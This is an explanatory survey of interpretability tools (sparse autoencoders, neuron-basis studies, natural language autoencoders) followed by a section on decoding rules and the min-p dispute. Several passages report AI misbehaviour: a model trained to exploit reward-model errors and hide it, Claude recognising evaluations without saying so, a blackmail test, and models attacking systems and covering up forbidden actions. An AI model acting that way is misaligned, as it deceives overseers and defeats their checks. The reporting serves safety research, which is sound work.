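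Strictly speaking, an attribution graph describes the transcoders, not the original model. The graph represents whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce as error terms, which nobody can interpret. It also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Researchers therefore need to check important links by changing the relevant feature in the original model.

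### Open releases and their limits

Few researchers have to train these tools from scratch. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs and transcoders for all sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B, as well as transcoders for tracing circuits. Some come from the models' own developers. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, dated May 2026 on Neuronpedia, includes an SAE with about 64,000 features for layer 15 of Qwen3.5-9B. For a single layer of a model with a width of 4,096, the two matrices of an SAE that size would contain about 524 million numbers.

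SAEs lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq argues that the usual way of reporting the damage hides this, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that the point seemed true, though the conversion to compute is hard to get right, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Newer SAEs may do better than the ones Bushnaq had in mind.

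SAEs have also compared badly with simpler methods. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a study of how models behave when they recognize a test. Near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing useful to the study, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. If researchers already know which property to look for, a difference of activations or a linear probe is the better first choice. SAEs may still help find properties that nobody has thought of.

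### The case for going back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata helped establish the original evidence for superposition. He and a colleague, Chris Olah, found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it and that he knows of no second published example. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, which is that it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report on the essay.

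Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements of the kind now common in image models, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained model. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind, whereas superposition predicts that they would pack unrelated things together.

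Language models are a harder test, partly because their neurons are more complicated. In models such as Qwen and Llama, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

Here g and u are learned vectors, and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector. If g·x is −3, SiLU gives −0.14 and the neuron has little effect. If g·x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and the sign of a depends on u·x. The same neuron can therefore add w in one context and subtract it in another, so it makes sense to examine its positive and negative activations separately.

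In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the remaining untidiness comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

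### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its many small MLPs, or experts, for each token.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in every run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

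Finally, AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested by giving them to a judge model.

| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict the strong activations token by token and put them in place of the ablated neuron | 73% of the restorable damage undone |
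| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% figure is weak evidence of a precise description, because a vague one is often enough to tell relevant text from random text. The token-by-token test is more demanding, since it requires predicting the right activation strength at the right token, but it covers only strong activations. A model might also find a theme in the passages that most activate almost any direction in activation space, so Tigges and colleagues ran baselines with random directions in their analysis of modes. The detection score, however, uses random text for comparison, so by itself it doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than arbitrary directions. Bushnaq's argument about SAEs also applies to the 2.9% rise in loss, which could correspond to a considerable amount of training compute.

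In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons, without training transcoders. *NeuronScope* (2026) also uses neurons as units, but sorts each neuron's activations into clusters and describes each cluster separately. For example, one neuron's activations fell into statements of cause and uses of a preposition.

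*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, distinguishes what activates a neuron from what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and prompts about the Gospel author John the Evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by the prompts that activate it, and an automatic description based on what activates it did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts.

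Neurons also need no labelled examples or extra training, so they are easy to try. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

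### Replies to Goodfire

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

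Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since they concern different things. Someone could describe each of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons well and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that the findings are not a full solution and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on. The purpose of interpretability is partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions should also hold for gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This seems to me the most useful of the replies, because anyone can run the test on the same open model.

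### Sentences instead of lists

SAE features and neurons both give the researcher a list of active units to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation h in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation, z, of less than 500 tokens.
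2. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads z without seeing h. A learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ.

Training aims to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients cannot pass through the verbalizer's text output, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation and becomes more likely to produce explanations like those that led to a smaller error.

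Training failed when both networks started as plain copies, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

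Always guessing the average activation gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

NLA explanations led to at least one discovery that researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before Claude used it, as though Claude had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

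### Does good reconstruction make the text true?

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two networks could end up using a private code based on word order or odd phrasing. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. It fell much more when they shortened the explanations or removed contradictions, but those changes also delete content.

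False details are a bigger problem. The explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle the passage did not mention. Such an error can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the explanations' claims about the input text, and found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. A better reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that individual claims are more accurate.

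Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect of a deletion can't show whether a particular claim is true.

All these checks concern the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is thinking require indirect tests. In one, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. Claude then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. In another test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, and Claude almost always gave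 one even though the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the resulting difference produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit does not mention the kind of number Claude should give.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They generated NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test in its output. They also counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations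 showed less awareness than Claude had openly expressed. The measure is suitable for comparing conditions but can't be used to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

NLAs did better than SAEs in a simulated investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An AI investigator with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the invented errors, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. However, the explanations from an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models either. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights may have contained information about the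 errors. This helps an investigator but makes it less certain that the information came from the activation.

### Cost, coverage and testing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models, and visitors to Neuronpedia can try the NLAs there. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers who use these models can therefore choose to describe them by neurons, learned features or sentences.

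| | Neurons | SAE or transcoder features | NLA explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | none | one network per layer | two large models for a chosen layer |
| Cost of reading one activation | almost none | one matrix multiplication | up to 500 generated tokens |
| Coverage | MLPs only, not attention | any activation, minus the reconstruction error | one layer, with 20% to 40% of the variance missing |
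| Vocabulary | a fixed set of neurons | a fixed set of features | anything a short text can express |
| Main test | predict the activation, then ablate | the same, plus reconstruction error | look for repeated claims, then edit and steer |

Explaining every token of a 1,000-token transcript with an NLA could require generating half a million tokens, and the verbalizer for a 70-billion-parameter model needs another 140 GB of memory. The variance that NLAs miss may also matter, just as the J-space matters for two-step questions despite its small share of the variance.

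Neurons are the easiest to test because they are part of the model and a description of one makes definite predictions. They now look like a better starting point than SAEs for explaining a particular mechanism, although most of the evidence is only weeks old. NLAs are better suited to a transcript that nobody understands yet, as long as someone then checks the explanation by other means. For example, when Claude answered 491, an NLA suggested that Claude had worked out the sum in advance, and the attribution graph supported this.

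### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but methods for translating activations into text are improving, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

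Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Nanda's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Neither decision shows that a full description in terms of neurons is impossible. Lindsey's team had been changing course for a year, and Goodfire published its neuron results only three weeks before the announcement.

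## How does the decoding rule change what a model says?

The decoding rule is separate from the model's weights, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and get different accuracy scores, when the rule changes. In extreme cases, the model reaches a solution under one rule but under another repeats the same sentence until the program stops.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and temperature

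Let p(v) be the probability of token v and z_v its logit. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

x = argmax p(v)

In the earlier example, "eight", "six" and "four" had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so greedy decoding gives "eight". (In practice, even greedy outputs can vary between runs.)

Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable second token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

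Beam search keeps several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps the best b:

score = (1/n^α) × Σ log p(x_t given the tokens before it)

Here n is the length of the text. Every extra token lowers the sum, so without the division by n^α short texts would have an advantage. With b = 2, beam search would find the text that starts with B. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers beam search excellent when the input largely determines the output, as in translation, but poor for open-ended writing.

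Other rules choose at random. The program draws a number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number up to 0.665 gives "eight", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "six", and a higher one gives "four". Sampling from the unchanged probabilities produces texts exactly as often as the model predicts them, so it is the right choice for studying the distribution itself. Most users change the probabilities first, usually with a temperature T:

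p_T(v) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z_u/T)

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| six | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| four | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is how software treats a temperature of 0. As T grows, all tokens approach equal probability. Temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas a newer method called power sampling aims to favour the most probable whole answers.

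### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, and Aboulalaâ estimates that the implausible tokens together typically get a few percent of the probability. At 3%, an answer of 500 tokens would contain about 15 of them on average, and the model has to continue from each one. Lowering the temperature makes such tokens rarer but never removes them, while truncation rules remove them by sampling only from a shortlist.

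| Rule | Tokens on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most probable tokens |
| Top-p, or nucleus sampling | the smallest set of most probable tokens with Σ p(v) ≥ p |
| Min-p | every token with p(v) ≥ m × p_max, where p_max is the highest probability |

All three then divide each remaining probability by the shortlist's total, so that the probabilities again add up to one.

The rules differ in how they respond to the model's confidence. The next table compares them on a peaked distribution, as might follow "The capital of France is", and a flat one, as might follow "The story begins with".

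| Rule | Peaked: 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | Flat: 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 1 token | 5 tokens |

Top-k always keeps three tokens, so in the flat case it discards two good options with a combined probability of 0.34. Top-p varies the number it keeps, but in the peaked case it keeps two doubtful tokens because the first two tokens total only 0.94, which is below its threshold. Min-p keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.09 in the peaked case and 0.024 in the flat one.

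*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to the research literature. It illustrates the method with an unfinished sentence about rainbows that stops at "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a 98.3% probability of coming next, which falls to 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises this only to 38.2% because it keeps many alternatives. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

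Programs usually apply the temperature before truncating, and this order affects which tokens are kept. At temperature 2, the peaked distribution becomes roughly 0.61, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.06, so top-p at 0.95 keeps all five tokens instead of three. Min-p at 0.1 also keeps all five. Temperature raises every ratio p(v)/p_max to the power 1/T, so a min-p threshold of 0.1 at temperature 2 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.1² = 0.01 on the original ratios. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

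### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

Text that a model considers very probable is often dull and repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues brought wide attention to this in 2020 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which also introduced top-p sampling. They found that beam search and low temperatures tend to produce generic text that goes round in circles, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*

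Part of the explanation is statistical. Aboulalaâ compares text to tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Nearly every sequence contains some tails, about ten on average. People's writing likewise contains a less expected word occasionally, and a text made up only of the most expected words is unlike anything in the training data.

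This explains the dullness better than it explains the repetition, which also involves feedback. Once a phrase has appeared, the model may give it a higher probability, and greedy decoding then selects it again. Pipis and colleagues saw this in current models. The next-token probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop, but the probability that the same text would follow rose with each repetition.

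### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the data for training assistants. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or word parts appeared at least 20 times.

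Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Small models looped more than large ones. At low temperature, the rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion, both trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems at temperature 0, compared with 13% for the 20 easiest.

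Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training answers, looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop just as rarely. Greedy decoding alone therefore can't explain the smaller model's higher rate, which Pipis and colleagues attribute to errors in what it learned.

On a problem about sorting letters into pairs, the student correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that each word was a sorted pair. When the researchers had the teacher continue from just before the final loop, also under greedy decoding, it made progress.

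They attribute such cases to a difference in difficulty, since restating a fact is easy to learn and finding the next step of a solution is hard. Suppose that at some point the training texts take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to an earlier one 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct, it does best in training by giving each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back keeps its probability of 0.3, which makes it the most probable single option. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time, even though the student gives moving on a total probability of 0.7.

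Pipis and colleagues tested this on an artificial task, in which a small transformer had to get from the start of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of five branches. It learned from example walks that sometimes returned to the start. Under greedy decoding it succeeded only 5.5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. In a version where the example walks also explored wrong branches, greedy accuracy was again close to zero, and a temperature of 1 raised it to 72%. But the average walk was still 67.4 tokens long, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, because randomness got the model out of the loop without making the correct branch any more probable.

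Raising the temperature works much better when the errors are small. In another version, the example walks chose each branch equally often, so the correct probability for each was 0.2. The model learned slightly uneven values, and the same branches tended to remain the most probable each time it returned to the centre, so greedy decoding kept revisiting them and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as those of a perfect learner. Greedy decoding also stopped looping altogether when the training data was changed so that the example walks favoured branches they had not yet visited.

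The artificial task also reproduced the growing confidence. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model behaved normally at first. But once it had repeated a loop a few times, its probability of repeating it again rose towards 1.

The real student models resemble the version with large errors. At high temperatures they mostly stop looping but still write much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, because it changes how often the program follows the wrong probabilities but doesn't correct them. Their evidence for the specific mechanisms comes mainly from the artificial task, supported by a few real answers, so other causes may contribute.

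### Accuracy at different temperatures

Repetition loops can also distort measurements of ability. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 with greedy decoding rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps. The gain came from fixing the loops, so the first score was a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

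Fan also compared two temperatures on 300 mathematics problems, averaging over 16 answers to each.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.4% | 73.3% |

Lowering the temperature helped the three weakest models most. The choice of temperature can also change the conclusion drawn about training. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.6 points higher than before on MATH-500 at temperature 1, but only 4.2 points higher at 0.6. Lowering the temperature without any training could achieve much of the improvement seen at temperature 1.

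Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, found that temperature had almost no effect on two instruction-tuned models. Mixtral-8x7B solved 30.4% of 240 arithmetic problems under greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1, while Qwen2.5-3B went from 11.7% to 12.1%. The base model OLMoE-7B fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover concludes that instruction tuning protects against randomness, but OLMoE was the only base model, and its decline amounts to about five problems. The models were also told to answer with only a number, so sampling had few chances to cause an error, compared with thousands in a long chain of reasoning.

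Average accuracy can hide opposite effects of temperature on individual questions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured the accuracy of four open models on each question in tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. When greedy decoding gave the right answer, accuracy fell from 100% as the temperature rose. When greedy decoding gave a wrong answer, accuracy started at zero, peaked at some positive temperature and then fell.

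The best temperature therefore depends on how many answers a user can try. If an answer is right with probability P, then all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − P)^k. The share of problems solved by at least one of k answers is known as pass@k. Consider two questions:

| | Greedy decoding | T = 1, one answer | T = 1, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 100% | 60% | nearly 100% |
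| Second question | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 94% |

Greedy decoding is better for a single answer, but repeating it 20 times adds nothing. Sampling is much better with 20 attempts, provided there is a way to identify the correct one, such as running tests on code.

Mixing temperatures can help because questions differ in their best temperature. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it did about 10% better than each fixed temperature for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit k. Spreading attempts evenly across temperatures did somewhat worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but it is a reasonable option for someone who can't tune the setting.

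### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more diverse text than top-p and other rules, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show both the strength of the claim and its main weakness.

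| Rule | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 84.9% | 81.5% | 75.2% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 84.9% | 83.2% | 80.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 84.9% | 83.3% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 32.2% |

Min-p is far better at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. But someone who wants correct answers has no reason to use those temperatures, since greedy decoding scores 84.9%. The best min-p result listed for this model is 85.1%, at temperature 0.3. That 0.2-point difference is much smaller than the standard error of 1 to 1.5 points that the paper gives for its main benchmark results.

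Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence on min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. Schaeffer (2025) recalls in a blog post of the same title that the work began when a Stanford doctoral student, after three months of trying to improve on min-p, came to feel that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show.

They started with the human ratings, for which participants had read sets of three stories and scored each set for quality and diversity. The paper compared min-p only with top-p, but a third of the scores in its raw data were for plain temperature sampling. It also pooled all the settings into a single t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain. In half of those settings, top-p had a threshold of 0.1, which makes it close to greedy decoding because it keeps only the most probable token whenever that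 token has a probability of at least 0.1. Participants rated the diversity of these stories at about 2 out of 10, which pulled down top-p's average.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used only the other half of the settings. Two kinds of rating, three temperatures and two rival samplers gave 12 tests, and min-p was significantly better in 5 of them at the 5% level. Even if min-p had no advantage, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of producing at least one significant result. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, min-p was significantly better only in quality compared with plain sampling at temperature 3.

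This is enough to reject the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equally good, because the correction is strict and min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. Both analyses also have a more basic problem in that all participants read the same three stories for each setting, so adding readers could not show whether the sampler was better or had just happened to produce three good stories.

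Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tried 31 temperatures and, for every sampler except plain sampling, six values of its own parameter. The tests took about 6,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors. To make the comparison fair, they drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, recorded the best score, and repeated this 150 times.

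A fair comparison requires trying the same number of settings for each sampler, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If all settings are equally good and random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten settings will look about 1.5 points better than average, and the best of two about 0.6. With equal numbers of settings, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompt format was suitable only for Llama models. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p did better for two Gemma models, and the other results hardly changed.

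The original tests of creative writing tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. GPT-4 Turbo judged stories from each sampler against stories from plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons, but a second run of the same setting with another random seed, listed in the revised paper, won 52.9%. The margin of error was 3.7 points.

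Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper in response. They added the missing scores, replaced top-p's win rate with a higher one, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, which they had based on a search with many false positives. Schaeffer objects that they made such changes after peer review had ended. Nguyen and colleagues also defended comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature, and they still conclude that min-p consistently outperforms other methods.

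Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in which participants read complete stories and had more time to read them. They also used higher thresholds for top-p and applied temperature before truncation instead of after. They say the study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p beat the other methods only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others. At temperature 2, for example, min-p beat the other methods in one setting but scored worse than it had at temperature 1.

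Both sides could be right about different questions. If the temperature has to be high, min-p reduces the loss of quality, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit there. If a user can choose the temperature freely, there is no good evidence that min-p gives more accurate answers. It is less clear whether min-p gives more varied answers at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that it did when they compared 20 settings of each rule on Mistral 7B, but Schaeffer and colleagues measured only accuracy in their GSM8K tests.

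### What a study should report

Other researchers can repeat a study's text generation only if they know the decoding rule, its parameter values and the order in which the program applied them. A sufficient description might read: "Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95; 16 answers per problem; at most 32,768 tokens, a limit that 4% of answers reached; settings chosen from 12 candidates on a separate set of problems."

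The length limit, which is easy to overlook, can lower a model's measured accuracy. When Fan made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B give an answer on reaching the limit, its accuracy at temperature 0.6 rose from 73.3% to 80.2%. Reinforcement learning had appeared to improve this model by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but with forced answers the difference was between −0.9 and 1.5 points, so the training had mostly taught the model to finish within the limit.

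A study that compares samplers or models should also try the same number of settings for each, and choose among them using problems that do not count towards the final score. Reporting greedy accuracy, sampled accuracy and the share of answers that loop helps show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or an unsuitable decoding rule. Studies that measure uncertainty need to specify whether they took the probabilities before or after applying the temperature.

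## Can a better decoding rule bring out hidden ability?

Fan's base model improved after reinforcement learning mostly because it stopped repeating itself. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for reinforcement learning in general. Usually, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The standard algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt's score with the average score of several attempts at the same problem.

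This training may teach a model new ways to reason, or it may mainly make the model produce solutions it could already find but rarely did. In the second case, a better decoding rule might get the same answers from the base model without further training.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a rule that favours texts the base model considers probable as a whole. If p(x) is the probability of a complete text x, power sampling aims to produce x with probability

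p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum covers every possible text. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α applies the same power, but separately at each token. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, and the only possible ones are "ab", "ba" and "bb". With α = 2, the two methods give different results:

| Text | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
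|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Low temperature adds the probabilities of the texts that begin with a token and then squares the total. This gives 0.44² = 0.194 for "a" and (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 for "b", so it starts with "a" only 38% of the time. Power sampling squares each text's probability before adding, which gives 0.194 for "a" and 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 for "b", so it starts with "a" 55% of the time. Low temperature reduces the probability of the most likely text from 44% to 38% because the two texts that begin with "b" are more probable together, though each is less probable on its own. Karan and Du expect the difference between the methods to matter in reasoning, where a natural-looking step can lead to a dead end.

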